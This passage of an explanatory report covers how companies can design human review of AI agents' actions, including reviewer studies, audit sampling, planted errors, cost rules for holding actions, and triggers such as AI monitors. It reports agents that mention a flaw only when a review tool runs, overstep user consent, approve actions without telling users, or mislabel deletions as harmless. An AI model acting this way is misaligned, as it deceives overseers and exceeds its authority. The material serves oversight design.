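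In one of the five research tasks to which Sun and colleagues applied their method, an agent's connection checks all passed only because the program was reusing saved replies. It had never contacted the live service. The agent found this and told the user when the review tool was running, but without the tool it did not mention the problem, so its report was misleading.

### Explaining a failure and stopping one

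In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) found a case where writing good incident reports was not evidence of being a good reviewer. The reviewers were all AI models, and the setting was a simulated online shop where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and adjust stock.

In the after-the-fact test, a model reads a complete run, is told that it failed, and picks one step to replace with a better action. The software tries the replacement five times, each time restoring the shop to its state just before that step and letting the original agent continue afterwards. The score is the success rate of these attempts minus the success rate when the agent's own action is replayed. In the live test, the model sees each irreversible action before it happens and may replace one, without being told whether the run will fail. Both tests used the same four models and the same 62 failing runs.

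| Model | Gain in success, after the fact | Gain in success, live |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 points | 30.6 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 points | 45.5 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 points | 32.9 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 points | 35.5 points |

GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best of 13 models at repairing failures afterwards and the weakest of five at preventing them live. Only its gap is statistically clear, so this is evidence that a model can be good at one skill and weak at the other, but not that this is usual.

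The model failed even though it intervened in all 62 failing runs and in only 3 of the 25 sound ones that Canale and Soulis had mixed in. It tended to intervene early, and 81% of its interventions on failing runs made the agent read something, compared with 41% to 48% for the other models. The agent then had to make the later decision alone and could repeat its mistake. A human reviewer who can hold an action is in an easier position, because she can keep it waiting while she asks a second question, whereas the models had one intervention each.

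The after-the-fact scores also overstate how well ordinary log review works. Those models started from the fact that the run had failed, while someone reading a log the next day usually doesn't know whether anything is wrong.

An agent can also leave out evidence because it never looked at it. In 33 of the failures in the simulated shop, some of the information was in images, such as a delivery slip with the true date written by hand. In 17 of these, the agent had opened no attachments. A summary by such an agent could be accurate about everything the agent had read and still lead a reviewer to approve the wrong refund.

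### What the agent must hand over

Each fault in the clinical cases suggests an entry that the record should include. The example is an agent that proposes a €60 refund for a late delivery.

| Entry in the record | Clinical fault it addresses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the rules, in their original words | Missing history | The customer's message and the refund policy now in force |
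| The exact action, which the software copies from the tool call | Blurred image | €60, the order number and the card that will receive it |
| The evidence, with links to the full source | Partial view | The courier's delivery scan, linked to the whole tracking history |
| Checks done, with the time and the system that answered | Tests nobody did | Live query to the payment service at 16:52, no earlier refund |
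| Material the agent had access to but did not open | Lesions nobody photographed | Two attachments, and the second page of the customer's orders |
| Everything else the run changed | Lesions nobody photographed | A new delivery address on the account |
| Anything that has changed since the agent looked | A rash that develops during the wait | A second message from the customer at 19:10 |
| Choices that no instruction covered | Questions the clinician did not ask | The policy does not mention strikes, and the agent counted strike days as late |

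The request also needs its deadline and the steps that would undo the action, or the reviewer can't tell how long she has.

Ordinary software should fill in every row except the last, because a model that has overlooked an attachment is unlikely to list it. The last row needs judgement, and models are only moderately good at it. Sun and colleagues deleted 484 requirements from the instructions for 100 programming tasks and asked models which behaviours the instructions had left open. The best score was 0.56 out of 1, so a blank last row is weak evidence that nothing was left open.

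If a required entry is missing, the software should send the request back to the agent before the reviewer sees it. The agent can fetch a missing document in seconds, whereas by the time a dermatologist asks for a new photograph, the patient has often gone home.

### Reading whole runs unprompted

Even a complete record covers only the actions somebody asked the reviewer to look at. She also needs to read some runs from beginning to end when nothing appears wrong, as a dermatologist does when examining all of a patient's skin.

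- Draw the sample at random from all runs, including those that never sent her a request and those that ended by reporting nothing to do.
- Add every run in which she has already found a wrong action. In London and Oxford, 8.3% of patients with a suspicious referred lesion had another cancer elsewhere, compared with 1.7% of the rest.
- Read the tool calls first and the agent's summary last, so that the summary doesn't decide what she looks for.
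- Compare the results with records that the agent can't edit, such as the bank statement or the mail server's list of sent messages.
- Note anything relevant that the agent did not open.
- For each fault, write down whether the ordinary record would have shown it.

If 2% of runs contain a hidden fault, a random sample of 30 has a 45% chance of including at least one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 150 runs, by the rule of three. The failed runs in ReplayRCA averaged 66 steps. If reading one properly takes half an hour, reading 30 takes about two working days, so most companies will have to accept a small sample each week and add up the results over a quarter.

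### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

A company can't work out its catch rate from its ordinary log, because the log contains only the errors that someone found. The clinical studies have the same problem with lesions that nobody biopsied. A company can get around this by planting a known number of errors.

Sun and colleagues have a good method for this, although they designed it to test models. They made 500 small changes to working programs, such as scoring answers by similar meaning when the documentation called for an exact match. A change qualified only if the program still passed its existing tests but failed a new test, written for that change, that the original program had passed. The first condition excludes errors that software would catch anyway, and the second confirms that the change is an error. Human reviewers then checked the explanation of each change and reached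 final agreement on 468.

For an agent that pays suppliers, the procedure could go like this:

1. List the errors that would matter, starting with ones that have already happened.
2. Copy a real, correct request and change one thing. For a wrong account number, use another account that the company owns, so that a slip in the test costs nothing.
3. Confirm that the automatic checks still pass, and have a second person agree that the request is wrong.
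4. Make half of the errors visible in the record. Put the other half only in the full log, for example as an unrelated change earlier in the run.
5. Mix them into the normal queue. Reviewers should know that planted errors exist but not which requests contain them, and the software must block these requests whatever the reviewer decides.
6. Count a catch if the reviewer rejects the request or asks for a check that would expose the error. Record separately whether she gave the right reason.
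7. Count how many correct requests she stops, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate.

Suppose that over three months the company plants 40 errors of each sort.

| Where the error is | Planted | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the record | 40 | 36 | 90% | 76% to 97% |
| Only in the full log | 40 | 10 | 25% | 13% to 41% |

The combined rate of 58% doesn't by itself show how many real errors the reviewer would catch, because the company chose to plant equal numbers of the two kinds. The real catch rate depends on the mix of real errors, which the whole-run readings can estimate. If 80% of real errors appear in the record, the catch rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 25%, or 77%. If only half do, it is about 58%. With the 80 to 20 mix, training the reviewer to read the record better could raise the catch rate by at most eight percentage points.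 Adding the missing entries to the record would raise it by 13, if she then caught those errors 90% of the time too.

Planted errors are easier to spot when they are frequent. If one request in ten contains a planted error and one in 300 contains a real one, reviewers will search harder than usual, and the measured catch rate will be too high. It is better to plant a few errors each week over a long period and at all hours, since a tired reviewer late on Friday will probably catch fewer.

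Two reviewers who read the same runs separately can roughly estimate how many errors they both missed. If one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15 and they have 10 in common, the second reviewer has found half of the first one's errors. If she finds half of all errors, there are about 30 in total. Together they found 25, so they both missed about five. The estimate assumes that they miss errors independently, but they both miss any error that the record doesn't show, so the true number is probably higher.

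Planted errors also cover only the kinds of error that somebody has thought of. When someone reading a whole run finds a new kind, it should go on the list of errors to plant the next quarter.

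## Calculating whether to hold, act first or call someone now

A company can work out whether an action should wait for review if it knows roughly how often its reviewer catches errors, how long her reviews take and how much undoing the action costs. The table gives the inputs, with invented figures for an online shop whose agent is about to email 5,000 customers.

| Symbol | Meaning | Email to 5,000 customers |
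|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the action is wrong | 2% |
| *s* | Catch rate | 80% |
| *L* | Review delay | 24 hours |
| *c*(*L*) | Expected cost of waiting that long | $200 |
| *H*(*L*) | Harm a wrong action does before the review takes effect | $40,000 |
| *R* | Cost of undoing it | $0, because nobody can unsend it |
| H-total | Harm if nobody ever catches it | $40,000 |

If the agent holds the action, the company pays the cost of waiting. It also suffers the full harm when the action is wrong and the reviewer misses the error, which has a chance of *p*(1 − *s*). Holding therefore costs

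*c*(*L*) + *p*(1 − *s*) × H-total

If the agent acts first, nobody waits. When the action is wrong and the reviewer catches it, the company bears the harm done so far and pays for the undo. When she misses it, the company again suffers the full harm. Acting first costs

*p* × *s* × (*H*(*L*) + *R*) + *p*(1 − *s*) × H-total

The last term is the same in both, because an error that the reviewer would miss does the same damage either way. Taking it out leaves the rule: act first when

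*p* × *s* × (*H*(*L*) + *R*) < *c*(*L*)

The reviewer's time also cancels out, since she reads the case under both arrangements. The rule leaves out correct actions that she stops by mistake. These mistakes are slightly worse if the agent has already acted, because someone then has to undo the action.

Two of the inputs are easy to get wrong. Delaying a wrong action loses nothing, so *c*(*L*) is the loss from delaying a correct action multiplied by 1 − *p*. *H*(*L*) should include everything the agent builds on the mistake before the review. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that the harm from a wrong step includes the whole chain of events it sets off.

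### Four actions

All four examples assume a 24-hour review delay and a catch rate of 80%, and the amounts are only illustrative.

| Action | *p* | *H*(*L*) + *R* | *p* × *s* × (*H*(*L*) + *R*) | *c*(*L*) | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a page on the company wiki | 2% | $20 | $0.32 | $50 | Act first |
| Email 5,000 customers | 2% | $40,000 | $640 | $200 | Hold |
| Freeze a bank card that seems stolen | 2% | $60 | $0.96 | $3,000 | Act first |
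| Cut access to the production system in a suspected breach | 20% | $200,000 | $32,000 | $500,000 | Act first, but a call is cheaper still |

The bank card is the easiest case. Freezing it by mistake embarrasses a customer at the till and takes a phone call to fix, but if the bank waited, a thief could spend for a day.

The answer for the wiki edit depends on the $50 cost of waiting, which assumes that staff need the corrected page the next day. Waiting may often cost less. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) studied 17 language editions of Wikipedia that began holding edits from unregistered and new users until a trusted editor approved them. Far fewer bad edits became visible. Unregistered users may have contributed less, but that drop wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and the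 other side effects were moderate at most. The study didn't measure what readers lost while correct edits waited. For unregistered users, the median wait is two hours on the German Wikipedia and more than 13 days on the Russian one. If waiting cost our company 20 cents instead of $50, the rule would favor holding the edit, though the choice would hardly matter with 12 cents at stake.

In the suspected breach, acting first costs far less than a 24-hour hold, but $32,000 is still a large loss. The company can also pay for immediate review, which is worthwhile when the price of the call plus the cost of waiting a few minutes is less than the cost of the cheaper of the other two options. For the wiki edit and the card, the cheaper option costs less than a dollar, so a call isn't worthwhile. For the email, it costs $200, so a call that brings a decision within an hour is worth up to about $190.

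Suppose an engineer can decide about the breach in ten minutes. If the cost of waiting rises evenly, that delay costs about $3,500. Suppose also that $50,000 of the $200,000 is the fixed cost of restarting production, and the rest grows with the length of the outage. Cutting access at once and having the engineer review the decision ten minutes later would cost 0.16 × $51,000, or about $8,200. The agent should therefore call her and wait. If she needed more than about 24 minutes, cutting access first would be cheaper.

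Acting first would also be better if restarting caused almost no disruption. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for using AI in software security, sets a similar condition. It lets software isolate a production machine on its own where someone has tested automatic restoration, and otherwise requires a person's approval. But assuming that damage grows evenly may understate the harm of waiting. An intruder who can copy the customer database in five minutes does most of the damage before the engineer has logged in, and in that case the agent should cut access and call her at the same time.

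### When slow review favours acting first

Waiting to send the email costs $200 a day, or $8.33 an hour. A wrong email does $40,000 of harm no matter when the reviewer looks at it. The cost of holding reaches $640 after about 77 hours, and under the rule, the agent sends the email unreviewed if the delay is any longer. The agent holds the email over a 63-hour weekend. If Monday is a public holiday, the delay is 87 hours and the agent sends it, although the email is as risky as before.

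The same thing can happen whenever costs grow steadily. Let waiting cost *w* an hour, and let a wrong action do *h* of harm an hour until the review, plus the fixed cost *R* of undoing it. Acting first is cheaper when

*L* > *p* × *s* × *R* / (*w* − *p* × *s* × *h*)

provided that *w* is larger than *p* × *s* × *h*. Otherwise holding is cheaper however long the review takes. (For the email, *h* is zero and the fixed $40,000 takes the place of *R*.) A bad reviewer has the same effect as a slow one. If she caught fewer than 25% of wrong emails, the rule would again say to send them without waiting.

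Adding back the errors that the reviewer misses shows why this is no argument for sending the email.

| Arrangement | Waiting, or harm from errors she catches too late | Errors she misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold, review takes 1 hour | $8 | $160 | $168 |
| Hold, review takes 24 hours | $200 | $160 | $360 |
| Hold, review takes 87 hours | $725 | $160 | $885 |
| Send now, review later | $640 | $160 | $800 |

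Sending the email without waiting for review costs $800 however long the review would take, so the holiday makes holding worse without making sending any better. If the email is worth $500 to the shop, the agent should send it after a one-day review, for a gain of $140, but should not send it at all if the review would take 87 hours. The shop could therefore pay up to $140 per email to cut the delay from 87 hours to 24. Following the rule blindly would also give a manager who found the checks annoying a reason to leave the reviewer's job vacant, since that would get rid of them.

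Asking earlier can also reduce delay. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person who is only occasionally available. Each unfinished task incurs a fixed penalty per period, but an agent can do other work while its question waits. Suppose the person has a one-in-four chance of being free to answer in any hour, and the agent has three hours of other work to do on the task. If the agent asks after finishing that work, it waits four hours on average. Asking at the start cuts the average added delay to 1.7 hours, because the answer often arrives while the agent is still working. Their model covers questions about missing instructions, but an agent can send an approval request early in the same way.

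### What waiting buys

Economists have studied a similar choice since the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, dealt with irreversible environmental decisions. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with a tract of land that someone can develop now or later. Development is permanent, and its future benefits are uncertain now but become known before the later decision.

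Suppose a government can dam a valley this year or next. The dam is equally likely to be worth $100 million more than the untouched valley or $60 million less, and by next year everyone will know which. Building now gains $20 million on average. If the government waits, it will build only in the good case, for an average gain of $50 million. Keeping the choice open is therefore worth $30 million, so the government should build now only if the extra year of use is worth more than that.

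In general, this value is the average payoff from making the best choice with the information, minus the expected payoff from the best choice without it. It is never negative, because someone who learns more can still choose what she would have chosen anyway. Economists call it quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

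The review rule is a small version of the same idea. If sending the email unreviewed would be worthwhile on average, $640 is the value of keeping the choice open until the reviewer has looked, and $200 is the cost of waiting a day. Fisher stresses that the option to postpone is valuable only because the decision-maker learns something by waiting, so irreversibility alone does not justify a hold. If the reviewer sees only a summary that hides the error, *s* is zero and the delay has no benefit.

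The company's decision differs from the valley example in two ways. The government has to wait for time to reveal the dam's value, whereas a company can pay to learn sooner. Leaving the valley alone also keeps both choices open, but waiting can be irreversible if a thief empties the account or an intruder copies the data in the meantime. Anyone who cites Arrow and Fisher in support of "when in doubt, hold" should first check whether the delay would rule out either choice.

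### A deferral rule without a clock

Computer scientists have a separate tradition of rules for passing decisions to people. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, test one on a model that predicts whether the Columbia River is above 18°C on a given day, warm enough to harm salmon. An expert can check the prediction. The rule sends it to the expert when

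chance of error × cost of that error > price of review + expected cost of the expert's own errors

In the paper's main example, a missed warm day counts as much as 100 reviews and a false alarm as much as three. If the expert is always right, a prediction that the river is cool needs review once its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, while a prediction that it is warm needs review only above 33%. Setting a review threshold for each kind of prediction is worth copying, because an agent can also be wrong when it decides to do nothing, and a queue of proposed actions contains none of those decisions.

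The river rule has no term for delay or for undoing anything, so a company can use it to decide whether a payment deserves review, but not whether the payment should wait for that review. The formula for holding or acting first assumes that a review will happen, so it can't be used to decide whether to review at all. A company can decide that by comparing acting first and reviewing later with never reviewing. The later review is worthwhile when *p* × *s* × (H-total − *H*(*L*) − *R*) exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time. If a wiki error that nobody corrects eventually does $500 of harm, the review is worth 0.016 × $480, or about $7.70, which pays for a few minutes of reading.

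### Inputs that nobody knows well

An agent's chance of error can rise sharply when it handles unfamiliar cases. Yu and colleagues report that the river model was wrong on about 7% of test days at its home station, but on 34% to 83% of days at ten other stations. A check for unfamiliar data flagged every day at all ten, so the system sent everything to the expert. A more elaborate estimate of *p* didn't necessarily help either. At the home station, an estimator that combined six kinds of warning sign ranked errors slightly better than the model's own confidence, but decisions based on it cost 0.567 reviews a day, compared with 0.416 for a simple rule based on confidence alone.

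*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out that a system that accepts a model's answer without review gets no data on whether that answer was correct. After an agent has acted unreviewed for a year, its owner may therefore have no better estimate of *p* than before.

Many decisions don't need a good estimate of *p*, the probability that the agent is wrong. With the other inputs unchanged, the agent would have to be wrong about 76% of the time before holding the wiki edit became the better choice, and 98% of the time for the card. For the email, the threshold is 0.6%. By the rule of three, showing that the error rate is below that would take more than 470 correct emails in a row, or nine years of weekly emails, so holding is the sensible default. It therefore makes sense to calculate the threshold first and work on estimating *p* only when the threshold is close to a plausible value.

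The catch rate may also differ before and after the action, in which case missed errors no longer cancel. Write *s*₁ for the catch rate on held actions and *s*₂ for the rate on actions that have already happened. Acting first is then cheaper when

*p* × [*s*₂ × (*H*(*L*) + *R*) + (*s*₁ − *s*₂) × H-total] < *c*(*L*)

Suppose the wiki page contains safety instructions, and an error that nobody ever corrects would cost $10,000. If the reviewer catches 80% of errors in held edits but only 40% in published ones, the left side rises from 32 cents under a single catch rate to about $80. That exceeds the $50 cost of waiting, so holding the edit becomes cheaper.

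*Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014) gives some reason to expect that delayed review works differently from review beforehand. In five of the six projects, a median of two reviewers responded when developers reviewed a change before adding it to the shared code; the median was one when they reviewed it afterwards. In three projects, only 6% to 8% of added changes drew any reply, and silence could mean that the change was fine or that nobody had looked. But reviewers of added changes tended to be more experienced, and in those projects the number of their reviews rose with the number of changes. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) reports that projects have since mostly stopped reviewing changes after adding them.

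The difference can also favour acting first, because readers may spot a mistake on a published page that a reviewer missed in the draft. Neither rate stays constant over a working day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou and Wynn, 2026) criticises most earlier deferral methods for assuming fixed reliability when fatigue and bias change how well people judge.

### Averages and rare disasters

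When copies of an agent repeat the same error, the worst case can be much worse even if the average loss is unchanged. Suppose the copies make 1,000 wiki edits before anyone looks, each edit has a 2% chance of being wrong, and each wrong edit costs $20. If the errors are independent, about 20 edits are wrong and the loss is about $400. If the errors instead come from a single misunderstanding that all the copies would share, there is a 2% chance that all 1,000 edits are wrong, costing $20,000, and a 98% chance that none are. The average loss is still $400 in that case. A staged rollout would reduce the worst case with little downside.

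The rule with the lowest average harm may also allow more severe failures. In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated agents carrying out 20-action tasks and compared ways of choosing which actions get the strongest checks, with each method using the same amount of computation.

| How the system chooses what to check | Average harm per task | Tasks with a severe failure |
|---|---|---|
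| Chance of error | 0.184 | 14.8% |
| Severity | 0.136 | 4.4% |
| Chance of error × severity | 0.120 | 5.8% |
| CASEL, which also weighs the cost of each check | 0.123 | 7.0% |

Multiplying chance by severity gave the lowest average harm, but ranking by severity alone gave the fewest severe failures. CASEL needed fewer human approvals than either. When Zhang and colleagues stopped it from matching the check to an action's reversibility, severe failures rose to 15.5% of tasks. That version could use only automatic verification, though, so the increase also reflects the loss of human approval and trial runs. Zhang and colleagues assumed how well each check works (for example, that human approval removes 96% of failures), so their simulation can compare rules but can't measure how much harm they would prevent in a real company.

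### Which actions to prohibit outright

Suppose an agent sends 20 commands a day to a live database, and each has one chance in 100,000 of destroying records worth $20 million. Review would prevent an expected loss of $160 per command. If waiting costs $200 per command, the formula favors acting first. Over 250 working days, that saves $200,000 on average but carries roughly a 4% chance of a $20 million loss that a reviewer would have stopped. That loss would bankrupt a company worth $10 million, so later savings could not make up for it. The company also could not know that the chance was really one in 100,000, because confirming it would take about 300,000 commands without a disaster, or 60 years.

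For such actions, a fixed prohibition is better than a calculation. The software blocks the agent from acting alone, whatever the agent estimates for *p* and *c*(*L*). Sensible candidates are destroying the last copy of important data, sending private records to outsiders, and changing the agent's own permissions.

Askell and Carlsmith argue in *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train its models, that firm rules make most sense when errors are severe, when judgement may not be robust enough, or when a lack of rules would invite manipulation. These reasons apply here too. Any formula that rewards urgency is particularly vulnerable to manipulation. A fraudster who writes to the agent that handles supplier accounts has little influence over how much a wrong payment would cost, but he can easily claim that the goods will ship only if the company pays tonight. If the agent believes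 him, *c*(*L*) rises and the formula favours paying.

Long lists of prohibitions cause harm as well. Askell and Carlsmith warn that rules fail in situations their writers did not foresee, and that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe. A blanket ban on cutting production access would leave an intruder inside until morning. Every unnecessary hold also adds to the reviewer's queue. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes how people who see too many approval requests start to approve them by reflex. If extra requests lowered the catch rate from 80% to 60%, the expected loss from missed errors in the email example would rise from $160 to $320 per email. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* predicts that, at high volume, checking a sample of actions afterwards will catch more errors than requiring approval for each one, but nobody has tested this.

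A short list covering harm that is both severe and irreversible seems best. Anthropic similarly keeps its "hard constraints" for some especially high-stakes behaviours. The software should check the list before it considers urgency, so that no deadline, real or invented, can override the list.

### Sorting by reversibility and urgency

Most other actions don't need exact figures, because one side of the formula is many times larger than the other. The table below gives a starting point, though cases near a boundary need the calculation. The rows take into account both how hard an action is to undo and how much harm it does before the review because, as Waghmare and Sufi caution, an action that someone can compensate for may still do serious harm first.

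| | Waiting for the reviewer costs little | Waiting for the reviewer costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **A mistake is cheap to put right after review** | Act first, and review in batches (a routine wiki edit) | Act first, and review soon (freezing a card that seems stolen) |
| **A mistake is costly or impossible to put right** | Hold (an email to 5,000 customers) | Call someone now (cutting production access in a suspected breach) |

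## What should send an action to a human

Nobody can sort 2,000 tool calls a day into that table by hand, so software has to pick out the ones that need a person. It can use a fixed list of action types, a risk score from a separate model, or the agent's decision to stop and ask. Each trigger misses some wrong actions, but they miss different ones, so it makes sense to use all three.

### Fixed lists

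The simplest list of actions that need human approval has one entry, such as purchases above a spending limit. *Approval threshold* (Rijo, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys advertising, has a $20,000 limit, and so needs a person's approval for a $25,000 purchase.

Google has tested a slightly longer list in simulated medical consultations. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) describes g-AMIE, an AI system that interviews patients by text. It is not allowed to give patients individual diagnoses or recommend treatment, tests or anything else tailored to them. A separate AI component checks each reply and rewrites any that contains such advice. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a clinical note and a draft message containing the advice. A physician later reads and edits both, then either sends the message or asks for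 a follow-up consultation.

Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. In a randomised crossover design, each scenario ran once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians had to follow the same limits as g-AMIE. More experienced physicians reviewed the notes without knowing who had done the interview, and a third group of physicians rated the results.

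| Share of scenarios | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview kept to the limits | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Interview definitely contained medical advice | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |

Zero definite lapses in 60 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to 5%. A single evaluator also judged whether each interview kept to the limits, and "medical advice" is a vague category. When three raters labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AI conversations, their agreement was 80%. In one interview, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful, which could be advice or just history-taking. A company can avoid much of this ambiguity by writing list entries that a program can check, such as "orders over €2,000", rather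 than ones that a model has to interpret, such as "sensitive messages".

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation, though the two times come from different studies. g-AMIE's long notes took slightly longer to review than the clinicians' notes. The list mostly got the decisions to a human, but human review did not reliably improve them. Physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in about 7% of scenarios and made them worse in 22%.

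Vedadi and colleagues name several weaknesses. The scenarios were artificial and text-only, with actors in place of real patients. The clinicians had no training in an unfamiliar way of working, so the study probably underestimates them. The reviewers had no special training either, and felt they had too few ways to contact the patient or escalate a case. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

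A fixed list also fails when the harmful action isn't on it. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) notes that an agent can stay under a card's spending limit and still exceed its authority, such as by switching to a cheaper supplier when the company had agreed only to renew with the old one. Rijo's advertising agent could place two orders of $12,500. Adding entries helps, but *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* warns that a very fine classification is a burden to maintain, while a coarse one blocks safe actions.

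Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends three tiers in AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*.

| Tier | Which actions | What happens | Equivalent here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Low-risk and reversible | The agent acts | No routine review |
| Notify | Medium-risk | The agent acts and the operator knows about it | Act first, if someone actually reviews it |
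| Approve | High-risk or irreversible | The agent waits for explicit approval | Hold |

Software at a gateway enforces the tiers before the agent can act. AWS also advises setting a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. That is sensible, but the tiers don't cover actions that are both irreversible and urgent, such as shutting out an intruder.

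Sending only irreversible actions to a human may produce few review requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by Anthropic customers' agents. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have some human involvement. For an agent that makes 2,000 calls a day, 0.8% is 16 requests. Sending almost every change to data would produce far more, about 435 a day for the same agent at the rate in Waghmare and Sufi's replay.

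Claude classified the calls in Anthropic's study, and for privacy reasons the researchers could not inspect the underlying data, though they checked the method on internal data where possible. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes reported one where there was none, so Anthropic treats the 73% as an upper bound. Customers may also review work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The sample covers one company's models and includes some tests. Claude also judged each call without seeing the customer's wider system, and it's hard to see how it could have detected, for instance, that deleting a volume at Railway also deleted the backups.

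### A score from a separate model

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a separate model judges actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, harmless tools on a fixed list, such as file reading, skip this check, as do edits inside the project. The model checks everything else with a quick pass that flags anything doubtful, then a slower pass that re-examines what was flagged.

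This system mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but misjudged the user as having consented. Asking an agent to tidy up a proposed code change does not give it permission to overwrite the project's history. A score may therefore also miss the purchase from the unauthorised supplier, since the purchase doesn't look dangerous.

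False alarms will outnumber real ones when dangerous calls are rare. If two of an agent's 2,000 daily calls are dangerous, these error rates give about eight false alarms a day and fewer than two real ones. A reviewer can manage that many, as long as she doesn't conclude from the first few that the alarms are always false.

A model may still catch dangerous commands better than a bored person. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. Only 13.6% stopped it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. But the testers had nothing at risk, and Anthropic was testing its own product, so the gap is probably smaller for a careful engineer working on a live system. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. This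 suggests asking people about fewer, larger decisions, although plans may simply need more correction.

Users should also know when a model is deciding for them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents. Users of the commercial agents often had to choose between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer they could barely see or control. Under the "Needs approval" setting, the Claude chatbot sometimes approved actions without telling the user, including the creation of an email draft. A draft does little harm, but a company that chose that setting for payments would reasonably expect a person to see each payment.

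### The agent's own decision to ask

In Anthropic's February study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic concedes that it may not have stopped at the right moments. Offering a choice between approaches accounted for 35% of its stops, and getting approval before an action for only 11%. Most of the questions seem to have been about what the user wanted, so they are weak evidence that Claude Code stops before risky actions.

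New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which works only while somebody is watching and so doesn't work for an agent left to run overnight.

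Manual approval appears even rarer in newer figures. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Auto mode became the default on several paid plans in August, and Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

Agents also seem to ask the user less often when doing a task than when asked to judge an action. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models the same scenarios in two forms, one where the model judged a proposed action and one where it had to do the task with tools. Every model asked less often when acting, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two forms differed in several ways, so the cause of the drop is unclear. But a company should test whether its agent asks by giving it real tools in a safe copy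 of the system, because a questionnaire may overstate how often it asks.

The same study found that models follow written rules well. When a policy settled the correct decision, the three models tested scored between 97% and 100%. So the agent's instructions should include the fixed list, even though software enforces it.

Without a rule, the number of requests depends heavily on the model. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) estimated how high each of several models would have to rate its own accuracy before acting alone. The thresholds ranged from 53% to over 100%, and a model's estimate of its own accuracy did not predict its threshold. Replacing one model with another could therefore double or halve the reviewer's work under the same policy. Training may help, since *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports that a model trained to ask better questions improved both at asking and at its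 tasks.

### Who decides that an action is urgent or reversible

An agent asking to act usually gives its own assessment of the action, which is often too favourable. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), three coding agents succeeded on 22% to 35% of their tasks, and all three overestimated their chances. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests this happens because an agent that has committed to an action tends to justify it rather than criticise it. The confidence figures are still useful for ranking, so a reviewer could start with the actions the agent is least sure about.

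A misunderstanding that leads an agent to a wrong action can also lead it to mislabel that action. Anthropic describes agents that mistake a shared resource for one used only in testing. Such an agent will propose to delete the resource and describe the deletion as harmless, so asking it to classify its own action adds no protection.

Claims of urgency are even less reliable, since they may come from a fraudster's email. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the separate model that approves actions in auto mode, partly so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something. When Anthropic's researchers showed the model the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on cases where Claude had overstepped.

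Clinicians face a similar problem. The Minnesota neurologist, for example, accepted a referring clinician's view that an e-consult was enough. The person making a request often knows something useful about its urgency, but someone else should check their judgment.

Where possible, the facts used to decide whether an agent's action needs human review should come from a source other than the agent. Software can read the price from the tool call and the cancellation terms from the contract, and the employee who needs the goods can enter the deadline. *Recursive Governance* (2026) has the business owner rate the potential harm and a risk officer countersign the rating. People disagree about such ratings too, but they don't change them mid-task to get the task done, as an agent might.

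### Combining the triggers

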